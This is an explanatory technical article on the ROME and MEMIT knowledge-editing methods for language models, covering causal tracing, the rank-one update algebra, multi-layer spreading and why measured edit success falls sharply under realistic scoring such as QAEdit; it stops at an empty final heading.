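# Why ROME and MEMIT edits to language models succeed unevenly and often fail to generalise

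## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answer to a factual question without retraining the model. A group around Kevin Meng and David Bau published two of the best-known methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), in 2022. Both change some of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. ROME changes weights in one layer of the model, and MEMIT changes them in several. Many of the early experiments used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. Both models are outdated by 2026, but most of the arguments about editing started with them.

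An edit targets a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The edit replaces the object with a new one, such as Paris. Researchers often choose false facts because a model that answers "Paris" after the edit is very unlikely to have learned that in training.

### From prompt to answer

A language model predicts text and doesn't store facts as a list of subject-relation-object triples. To test whether it has a fact, researchers turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and look at how the model continues it.

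The model takes in the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has "Space" as one token but breaks "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the subject's name ends on the token "le". Each token becomes a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and that vector goes through a stack of 48 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back:

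h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. Since the stream is a running sum, whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

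In GPT-style models, attention draws only on earlier positions. At the token "le", the model has processed only "The Space Needle", so it has no information yet on whether the question concerns the city, the height or the architect. A change to the computation at that token is therefore the same for all three questions, and later positions have to select the information relevant to the question. At the final token, "of", the model converts the last vector in the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

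An MLP layer contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The second matrix takes in a vector called the key and outputs a vector called the value. ROME and MEMIT both change this matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a different value.

### Why change the weights at all

The practical reason for editing a model is that facts go stale and retraining is expensive. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), who introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, had in mind search models that need breaking news and companies that want a model to have specialised knowledge of their products. A model can also be updated by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) points out that fine-tuning a full model takes a lot of computation and risks eroding unrelated knowledge.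 By contrast, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still gives much the same reason for editing newer models.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, also used editing to test ideas about how models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, and said they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. If a particular matrix stores the location of the Space Needle, rewriting that matrix should change the answer however the question is worded, and should leave the locations of other things unchanged. If both things happen, the researcher seems to have found where the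 fact is stored and understood how it is encoded well enough to change it.

A successful edit at one place in a model is reasonable but weak evidence that the fact was stored there. The model might respond to a new vector at a place where the old fact never was. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which the evidence from editing looks very strong but the localisation is wrong. In that example, an edit to a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

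### Causal tracing

To find a candidate location for edits, the ROME team used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. This garbles "Space Needle" and makes "Seattle" much less likely. The restored run starts from the same garbled input, but the researchers replace the state at one chosen position and layer with the one from the clean run, then let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that single state carried much of the information needed to predict it.

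The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is how much that probability rises in the corrupted run when the state is restored to its value from the clean run.

Meng and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to about 8.5 percent, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15 (counting from 0), on the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the loss. The discovery was the large effect at this early site. States near the top of the network at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its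 answer from them.

They then tested whether the MLP or attention parts of the layers were responsible. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They then froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state and restored the residual stream again. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states higher up still had most of its effect. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. An early clean state therefore seems to help mainly because the MLP layers above it can process it.

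The 6.6 points come from restoring ten consecutive MLP layers together. Restoring the output of one MLP layer by itself generally had a negligible effect, which the team took to suggest that the decisive information builds up across layers. So from the beginning, the tracing evidence pointed to a region of the network and gave no particular reason to think that one layer in it holds a fact alone.

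Individual results also varied somewhat around the averages. For "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was the first word of the name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that researchers have mostly stopped using the noise version of the method because its success depends so heavily on the noise level. Meng and colleagues had already found that noise at one standard deviation barely damaged the answers and left too small a gap to measure.

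Still, the basic finding has held up fairly well on newer models. Park and Jo found the same early site, mostly in MLP layers, in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and can use text on both sides of a gap. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found the same pattern for most of the GPT and LLaMA families. For Qwen models, they concluded that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers do, whereas Park and Jo saw early attention as a secondary effect. It isn't clear who is right, and Choe and colleagues' own experiments partly conflict. In a small Qwen model, cutting out the most important MLP layer removed 84 percent of the measured effect, while cutting out the most important attention layer removed only 8 percent. They attribute this result to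 information bypassing the blocked attention layer.

### The localised storage hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose an account of how recall works. Middle MLP layers receive a vector that encodes the subject and return vectors that encode facts about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream at the last subject token. Attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer. Their account therefore locates a fact in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

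*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, conjectures that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. It bases this on earlier work, which found that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour surprisingly little. If the middle layers are interchangeable, ROME can write the whole fact into one of them (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) and ignore the others.

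The conjecture goes well beyond what the traces show. Even if one layer could store a fact, training may not have stored it that way. If the old fact is spread over ten layers, a new one written into a single layer has to outweigh whatever the other nine still contribute. MEMIT had already partly dropped the single-layer idea. In GPT-J it spreads the change across six layers, 3 to 8, because a range of MLP layers is thought to act jointly in recall. Later experiments further weakened the link between location and editing by finding that tracing results do not predict which layers are best to edit.

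### Four tests of an edit

Suppose someone has edited a model so that the Space Needle is in Paris. Researchers put four kinds of question to it.

| Test | Example question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Space Needle is located in the city of … | Paris |
| Paraphrase generalisation | Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Specificity | Pike Place Market is located in the city of … | Seattle |
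| Propagation | In which country does the Space Needle stand? | France |

Efficacy is success on the prompt used to make the edit. Paraphrase generalisation is success on prompts that word the same fact differently. Newer papers often use other names. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses "rewrite accuracy" for efficacy, "rephrase accuracy" for paraphrase generalisation and "locality" for specificity. It also uses "portability", which covers related questions, such as those about the fact's consequences.

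Specificity is how well an edit preserves facts that should not change. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris can fail on specificity in two ways. The model may also place other Seattle landmarks, such as Pike Place Market, in Paris, or it may get other facts about the Space Needle wrong, such as answering "Paris" when asked who designed it. A model can make the second error without the first, so a test that only checks other landmarks can miss it.

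Propagation means updating the other facts that follow from the edited one. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences the ripple effect, and define it as all the triples that a model would have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Some edits have few consequences, but moving Rome from Italy to France has many, including changes to the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. Of the four tests, this is the hardest to define precisely, because someone has to decide which facts follow from the edit. To keep it manageable, Cohen and colleagues tested only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object.

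Most test questions in the early literature come from two datasets. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) contains questions and answers with human-written paraphrases, and researchers use it mostly to test inserting true facts. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records. Each contains a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers the edit should not change.

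ROME scored close to perfect on the first of the four tests. After a ROME edit on zsRE, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer the highest probability 99.8 percent of the time. On CounterFact the figure was 100.0 percent, but under a more lenient rule that counts an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Other results are uneven. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the QAEdit benchmark showed that success on the edited prompt can degrade when the questions are natural and the model has to write its answer freely. Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods which reliably change one fact often fail to change the facts that depend on it. Ye and colleagues describe a consensus in the field that edits generalise extremely poorly to complex questions, but they dispute it, based on evidence from recent models in ordinary chat.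 The puzzle is why a weight change that so dependably produces "Paris" after one sentence is much less dependable after a paraphrase of that sentence, or after a sentence whose completion plainly follows from the edited fact.

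## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite the weights

Both methods treat W, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory that returns a value for every key. Meng and colleagues took this view from models of associative memory that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson published in 1972. If the columns of a matrix K are keys and the columns of a matrix V are the corresponding values, then a matrix W that makes WK close to V stores those pairs, because multiplying W by one of the keys gives roughly its value.

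The match is only rough because space is limited. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W has about 10 million weights. If a layer holds many more than 6,400 keys, they can't all point in independent directions. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a lookup then returns a weighted blend of the stored values. Because no group of weights is used only for the Space Needle, an editing method has to change the whole matrix, altering one output a lot and the others as little as possible.

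### ROME: key, value, insertion

ROME first computes a key for the subject. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and differ only in their openings, and records the vector that enters W in layer 18 at the last token, "le". The key, k*, is the average of these vectors. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used 20 random openings that the model had generated, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens.

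Attention lets earlier words influence the vector at "le", so a key taken from a single text would partly reflect that text. Without the openings, ROME's combined score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of its efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores) dropped from 89.2 to 86.1. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the original ROME code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys. It also measured the effect of averaging on paraphrases alone, counting a paraphrase as a success if the new object became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, 95.75 percent of paraphrases succeeded with averaged keys and 88.67 percent with keys from the bare prompt.

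Some of this gain may come from the way CounterFact words its paraphrases. In the sample record in Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper, a question about the American football player Percy Snow follows the unrelated sentence "It is found in the Indomalayan realm." Computing the key with random openings helps an edit carry over to paraphrases like this one, but it helps less when a paraphrase refers to the subject by another name.

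ROME then looks for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". No weights change at this stage. The method runs the model on the prompt, replaces the MLP's output at "le" in layer 18 with a trial vector z, and improves z by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting its 1,600 numbers in the direction that most reduces a loss. The loss has two parts:

L(z) = [average of −log P(Paris) over the prompt with different openings] + λ · [change in the predictions after "Space Needle is a"]

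The first part falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second penalises changing what the subject is, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the model's predictions with and without z. The penalty doesn't fully prevent essence drift. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

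The search produces the value v* in at most 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. This setting matters in later tests of what an edit attaches to.

The key is the same for every relation, so v* has to carry all the information about location. But the loss is low for any vector that makes "Paris" likely after this one prompt. A vector that encodes "located in Paris" would work, but one that pushes the model towards "Paris" whatever the question may also work. The penalty applies only to changes in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so subject overfitting can still occur.

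The last step is to insert the pair. ROME needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and otherwise behaves as much like W as possible. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write the problem like this:

minimise ‖ŴK − WK‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The bars stand for the sum of squared entries, so the first half measures how much the outputs for existing keys change. Lagrange multipliers, the usual tool for minimising something under a constraint, give the condition

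(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

Here Λ is a vector still to be found, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives ROME's update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint Ŵk* = v* gives Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the residual, the difference between ROME's target value for the key k* and the value that W currently returns for it. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the output for k* changes by exactly the residual.

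ROME's change to the weights is a column, Λ, times a row, k*ᵀC⁻¹. This product is a matrix of rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. All 10 million weights can change, but 8,000 numbers determine the change, 1,600 in Λ and 6,400 in C⁻¹k*. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, k*ᵀC⁻¹.

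Meng and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that training had already made W the best least-squares memory for its keys and values. Gupta and colleagues reach the same formula without that assumption, because they only try to keep W's outputs unchanged, whatever those outputs are. The formula would therefore work even on a matrix that never stored facts, which is one more reason a successful edit is weak evidence about storage.

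### How much of the change another prompt gets

The formula also determines how far an edit reaches. Multiply both matrices by some other key k and subtract:

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the residual, the change that the edit was meant to make. The second factor is a number that scales this change for an input with key k. It equals 1 when k is k* and 0 when the two keys are orthogonal under the inner product defined by C⁻¹. It can also be negative or larger than 1.

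As a small example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged before the edit. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2). The residual is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2) and the denominator is 1, so the update adds −1 and 2 to the first column of W. The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Input | Key | Fraction of the change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
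| The edited subject | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| A reworded prompt | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |
| Another reworded prompt | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0.4) |
| An unrelated subject | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both reworded prompts get 60 percent of the change, which is (−0.6, 1.2). The key (0.6, 0.8) happens to reach the target exactly, because its old value already had 0.8 in the second entry. The key (0.6, −0.8) gets the same change but ends up well short. The result depends on a prompt's old value as well as on the fraction of the change it gets.

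In the example C has no effect. In a real model it records which directions the keys use often. Nobody can list the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text, for all kinds of tokens, not only names. The inverse of C gives little weight to directions that many tokens share and a lot of weight to rare ones. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so that the first direction is the common one, and k* = (1, 1). A key (1, 0), which shares only the common direction with k*, gets 20 percent of the change. A key (0, 1), which shares only the rare direction, gets 80 percent. With the identity in place of C, both would get 50 percent. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive the same fraction in *Knowledge in Superposition* and describe it as a normalised dot product in whitened space, meaning after a rescaling that makes all directions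 equally common.

A paraphrase changes the key if it changes the subject's name or the words before it. Words after the name don't affect the key, so "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle can be found in" have the same key and get the same fraction of the change. If an edit works on one of them and fails on the other, the cause must lie in the value or in how later layers use it. "Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle?" changes the key because it puts new words before the name. Using another name for the tower also changes the key.

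Yan and colleagues measured how much keys change in LLaMA-2, using a normalised version of the same similarity. For 100 CounterFact examples, they tested ten rephrasings of each subject, shuffled the subject's tokens, and added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. Rephrasing and shuffling generally cut the similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of a random key. The added text lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. Shuffling is a slightly unfair test, since a shuffled name no longer clearly refers to the subject, but the results for rephrased names matter to anyone who wants an edit to hold in ordinary use.

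A paraphrase that receives only a fraction of the intended change can still produce the new answer. The model answers "Paris" once the score for "Paris" exceeds the score for "Seattle", and 60 percent of the change might be enough. Choosing a larger change might therefore rescue weak paraphrases, but it would also affect other subjects more. If a paraphrase gets 0.4 of the change and Pike Place Market gets 0.2, doubling the change doubles the effect on both. The choice of v* cannot alter the ratio between them, because the ratio depends only on the keys and on C. Missed paraphrases and damage to other subjects are therefore closely linked in these methods.

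Yan and colleagues turn this into two bounds. For a given value, a key's similarity to k* must be above a minimum for every wording that should trigger the edit, and below a maximum for every subject that should not. Their derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the edited layer affects the answer through only one attention layer. Still, measurements on LLaMA-2 suggest that real keys break both bounds, because rewordings of the same subject produce dissimilar keys and the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlap.

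On average, an edit spills over very little to other inputs. If C is the average of kkᵀ over Wikipedia tokens, the mean squared fraction of the intended change that those tokens receive is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The denominator averages 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, which is the number of entries in a key. For a subject with this average value, a random token would receive about one eightieth of the intended change in root-mean-square terms. This fits the remark by Meng and colleagues that zsRE's specificity score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because the score is based on random facts, while related subjects are most at risk.

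To examine the exceptions, Hu and colleagues computed the fraction for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects, in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, and closer still in larger models, but every layer of every model had some large values. In layer 0 of GPT-J and three smaller GPT-2 models, the fraction for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. Editing that layer to make French the native language of one would also make it the native language of the other. The fraction for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" was 1.00 in layer 0 of GPT-J.

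Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs overlap because the facts are related; both men were native Russian speakers. A simpler explanation may be that the key comes from the last token of the name, which layer 0 has had little chance to combine with anything else, and the names in each pair end the same way. ROME edits middle layers, not layer 0, so these two examples probably exaggerate the damage that a normal edit would do, although Hu and colleagues also found overlapping pairs in later layers.

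### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

MEMIT uses the same picture of W as a memory but inserts a whole batch of facts together. Within one layer, it looks for the matrix that minimises the sum of two errors: the squared error on the old keys and values, and the squared error on the new ones. Write K₁ for the new keys and R for their residuals, one column per edit. The best change to the matrix is

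Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix C₀ represents the old keys. Meng and colleagues set it to λ times the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, with λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. We can read λ as the number of old memories to preserve in the layer, each weighted the same as one new fact. In MEMIT, λ therefore sets how much weight old memories get relative to new facts, whereas the scale of C has no effect in ROME because it cancels between the numerator and denominator.

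MEMIT's constraint is therefore soft. ROME requires Ŵk* = v* exactly, however much this changes the outputs for other keys, while MEMIT allows some error on the new fact if removing it would cause too much error on other keys. For a single edit, MEMIT changes the edited key's output by the fraction q/(1 + q) of the residual, where q = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, q is 1, so the output moves only halfway from the old value to the target. The new matrix has rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), and it maps k* to (0.5, 1).

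Every other key also gets half the change ROME would have given it. So for one edit in one layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by a number below 1, and the size of its effect on paraphrases relative to neighbouring subjects stays the same. Experiments on GPT-J agree with this. As Meng and colleagues raised λ, specificity rose while efficacy and paraphrase generalisation fell, and the combined score peaked when λ was around 10,000.

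Before changing any weights, MEMIT computes a target vector z for each fact at the end of the edited range, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. Gradient descent finds a vector δ that makes the model predict the new object when added to the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. The target z is the original stream vector plus δ. ROME instead optimises the output of one MLP. The loss in the MEMIT paper contains only the probability of the new object, with no penalty for essence drift, but MEMIT caps the length of δ at three quarters of the length of the original stream vector.

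MEMIT then spreads the work over the six layers, starting from the bottom:

1. Compute the gap between z and the current stream vector after layer 8.
2. Set the residual for layer 3 to one sixth of that gap and apply the batch update to layer 3.
3. Run the model again, since the change in layer 3 affects everything above it, and measure the remaining gap.
4. Give layer 4 one fifth of what remains, layer 5 one quarter, and so on, until layer 8 gets all of it.

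If every layer delivered its full share, each would close one sixth of the original gap. Because the constraint is soft, layers may deliver less, but remeasuring the gap at each layer makes up for part of the shortfall. For example, if each layer achieves only half of its assigned change and the stream carries every addition unchanged to layer 8, the six layers together would close about 77 percent of the gap, while a single layer would close 50 percent.

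The second assumption is doubtful. MEMIT computes δ for the stream after layer 8 and uses a scaled-down copy of it in layer 3, although layers 4 to 8 then process whatever layer 3 adds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested the individual shares on Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They added one layer's share to its MLP output, left the other layers alone, and measured how much the probability of the new object rose. The last layer's share raised it by almost 1.0, but the first layer's share raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models. When they optimised a residual separately for each layer, the rise was almost 1.0 at every layer.

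The test makes spreading look worse than it is. The last layer's share was the whole of δ, while the first layer's share in GPT-J was one sixth of it, so the first layer was bound to do less alone, and MEMIT never relies on it alone. Stronger evidence against spreading comes from BLUE, a variant that updates only the first and last layers of the range and computes a residual for each directly. In 12 experiments with successive batches of edits, adding BLUE improved MEMIT and three related methods by an average of 35.59 percent. Li and colleagues also prove that the error from spreading has an upper limit that grows with the distance from the last layer and the size of the batch, but they acknowledge that the error itself may not grow.

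Spreading the update across layers may be unnecessary for small numbers of edits. Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT's batch update on a single layer and found that it worked for batches of up to 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, using several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

### Does the exact constraint matter?

Meng and colleagues found that with only a few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases but had slightly lower specificity. They thought ROME's exact constraint was the likely reason. That would make sense if MEMIT's softer update left some edits too weak to work when a paraphrase triggered only part of the change. But the two methods also differ in how many layers they change, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraint.

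Gupta and colleagues separated the effect of ROME's exact constraint from the effect of spreading an update over several layers. They ran both methods on one layer, one edit at a time, with 1,000 CounterFact facts and a corrected version of ROME. On paraphrases, under CounterFact's lenient scoring rule, ROME scored 97.9 percent and MEMIT 97.85 in GPT-2 XL, and 97.25 and 97.05 in GPT-J. The difference was clear only in Llama-2-7B, where ROME scored 96.7 percent and MEMIT 91.7. When the researchers spread both methods' updates over several layers, that gap nearly disappeared, with 98.1 percent for ROME and 97.99 for MEMIT. The exact constraint seems to help a little in some models, and spreading can make up for its absence.

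They also built EMMET, a version of ROME that inserts a whole batch under exact constraints, and found that it performed almost the same as MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 edits. They attribute this to k* being an average over random openings, which only approximates the key of any real prompt, so hitting the target exactly at k* gains little. This explanation is plausible and also applies to ROME, where the prompt used to make the edit has a key slightly different from k* and so gets a fraction slightly different from 1.

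But the EMMET result is weaker evidence than it looks. Some subjects in a large batch have very similar keys, and exact constraints that assign different values to similar keys make the calculation unstable. Gupta and colleagues stabilised EMMET by adding 0.1 to the diagonal of one of its matrices. This makes the constraints inexact and EMMET's formula algebraically equivalent to MEMIT's, with 0.1 in the role of λ, so it is not very surprising that the two methods give similar results. The single-edit comparison doesn't have this problem.

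### Assumptions built into both methods

ROME and MEMIT both take the key for a fact from the last token of the subject's name. Causal tracing supports this choice on average, and when Meng and colleagues tried ROME at other token positions in GPT-2 XL, paraphrase generalisation, specificity or both got worse. But the last token may be only a fragment of a word. *SUIT* (2025), which presents a newer editing method that also uses the last token, gives the example of "Chrome", where that token is "rome". The choice works if earlier layers have gathered information about the whole name into the vector at that token. For names such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the first word was decisive in the traces, the methods may not be editing the key that matters most for recall.

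They also define the fact with a single prompt. The search for the value puts many different openings before "The Space Needle is located in the city of", but it never rewords the prompt itself or uses any consequence of the fact, such as the country the tower would now be in. Nothing in the loss rewards producing "France" when someone asks for the country. If the new value does produce it, this is because later layers happen to process the new vector much as they process vectors for things that really are in Paris.

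Finally, both methods edit facts in one direction, from subject to object. The new value appears when the model reads "Space Needle". A question about famous towers in Paris contains "Paris" but not "Space Needle", so its keys will usually get almost none of the change. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as separate associations, and changing both takes two edits.

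## Scoring experiments: why reported success ranges from 99 percent to below 60

Under CounterFact's lenient rule, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. By this rule, Meng and colleagues measured an efficacy of 100.0 percent for ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 99.9 percent on 2,000 facts in GPT-J. On paraphrases, ROME scored 96.4 and 99.1 percent, respectively.

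Suppose that after the Space Needle edit a model gives "Paris" a probability of 3 percent, "Seattle" 1 percent and "the" 20 percent. The edit passes because "Paris" is now more likely than "Seattle", although a user who lets the model finish the sentence will probably not see "Paris". The rule does avoid penalising a model for starting its answer with "the" or "downtown". Even before any edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false object for 22.2 percent of the facts, so scores don't start from zero.

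Meng and colleagues also reported the new object's average lead over the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the lead was 97.9 percentage points on the prompts used to make the edits, so nearly every edit must have made the new object the model's top choice, and a stricter rule would have changed little. On paraphrases the lead was 62.7 points. Every paraphrase could have given the new object a lead of about 63 points, or 63 paraphrases in 100 could have made it almost certain while the rest gave it a tiny lead. In the second case, a third of the paraphrases might produce some other answer, and nearly all of them would still pass.

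The ROME team examined text that the edited model wrote freely. Fifteen volunteers compared samples after 50 edits, made either with ROME or with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent. Meng and colleagues concluded that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their automatic measures had missed. Later tests that graded whole answers found a much larger problem of this kind.

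### The same edits under three rules

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) applied three scoring rules to the same edits. They edited GPT-J with MEMIT, 16 facts at a time, using 2,048 CounterFact records. For comparison, they put the 16 new facts in the prompt without changing the weights (in-context editing).

| Scoring rule | MEMIT | In-context editing | Unedited GPT-J |
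|---|---|---|---|
| The right object is likelier than the alternative | 86.6 | 79.4 | 61.4 |
| Share of answer tokens that are the model's top prediction | 31.2 | 39.1 | 9.5 |
| The answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 46.2 | 51.1 | 20.0 |

These scores cover all of CounterFact's test questions, including those about neighbouring subjects, which GPT-J often didn't answer as expected even before the edit, so the 31.2 is not a success rate for edits. The change in ranking matters more. Of the four methods tested, MEMIT came first under CounterFact's own rule, last when the right tokens had to be the model's top predictions, and behind in-context editing when the model had to write the answer.

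Searching generated text for the expected answer can also misjudge it. Pohl and colleagues had people check 200 answers and found that string matching agreed with the human judgments about 90 percent of the time at a length of 24 tokens. False matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens. Given "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament for over 30 years. This text was marked correct only because it later named Rome, the expected answer, as his birthplace.

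### QAEdit and the Mirage study

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score edits the way people would use them. Its dataset, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 picked out the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question. One record contains the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer "Horacio Coppola".

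For each model, Yang and colleagues kept only the questions it had answered wrongly (between 10,213 and 12,715), so a success on QAEdit is a corrected error. They made one edit at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model, and tested six methods: ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT, FT-M (a form of fine-tuning), MEND (a trained network that predicts weight changes), and GRACE and WISE, which both add a separate memory to the model.

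They scored every edit in two ways. The usual method gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the answer to the length of the correct one, and counts the share of tokens that match. The realistic method adds a short instruction before the question, lets the model generate from its own earlier tokens until it stops by itself, and has GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer. The table gives the percentages for the prompts used to make the edits.

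| Model | Method | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic | zsRE, realistic | CounterFact, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 74.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| Mistral-7b | ROME | 84.5 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 86.6 |
| Mistral-7b | MEMIT | 85.0 | 56.3 | 70.7 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3-8b | MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

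People usually quote 38.5 percent from this paper, which its abstract compares with about 96 percent in earlier reports. That figure is the average of all six methods on QAEdit in Llama-2-7b-chat, including GRACE at 1.2 percent, WISE at 21.6 and MEND at 33.3. ROME and MEMIT average about 57 percent in the same test. The claim that these two methods succeed less than 60 percent of the time comes from results like these. It holds for four of the eighteen realistic scores in the table, which are those for both methods on QAEdit in Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. On QAEdit's paraphrases, the two methods' realistic scores ranged from 41.1 to 57.0 percent. These results are all for single edits. A separate problem is that both methods scored close to zero on QAEdit after 1,000 edits in a row.

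Yang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the scoring and consider QAEdit only moderately harder than the older datasets. For ROME and MEMIT, the dataset seems to matter more than they suggest. In Llama-2-7b-chat, switching from usual to realistic scoring lowered ROME's score by 16 points on CounterFact and 37 on QAEdit. One possible reason is that QAEdit's answers are longer. They include full names and dates, while CounterFact has only 749 different objects, many of them single common words such as "English" or "Paris". A model can make more mistakes in a longer answer, and most of them don't count under the usual scoring.

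### One change at a time

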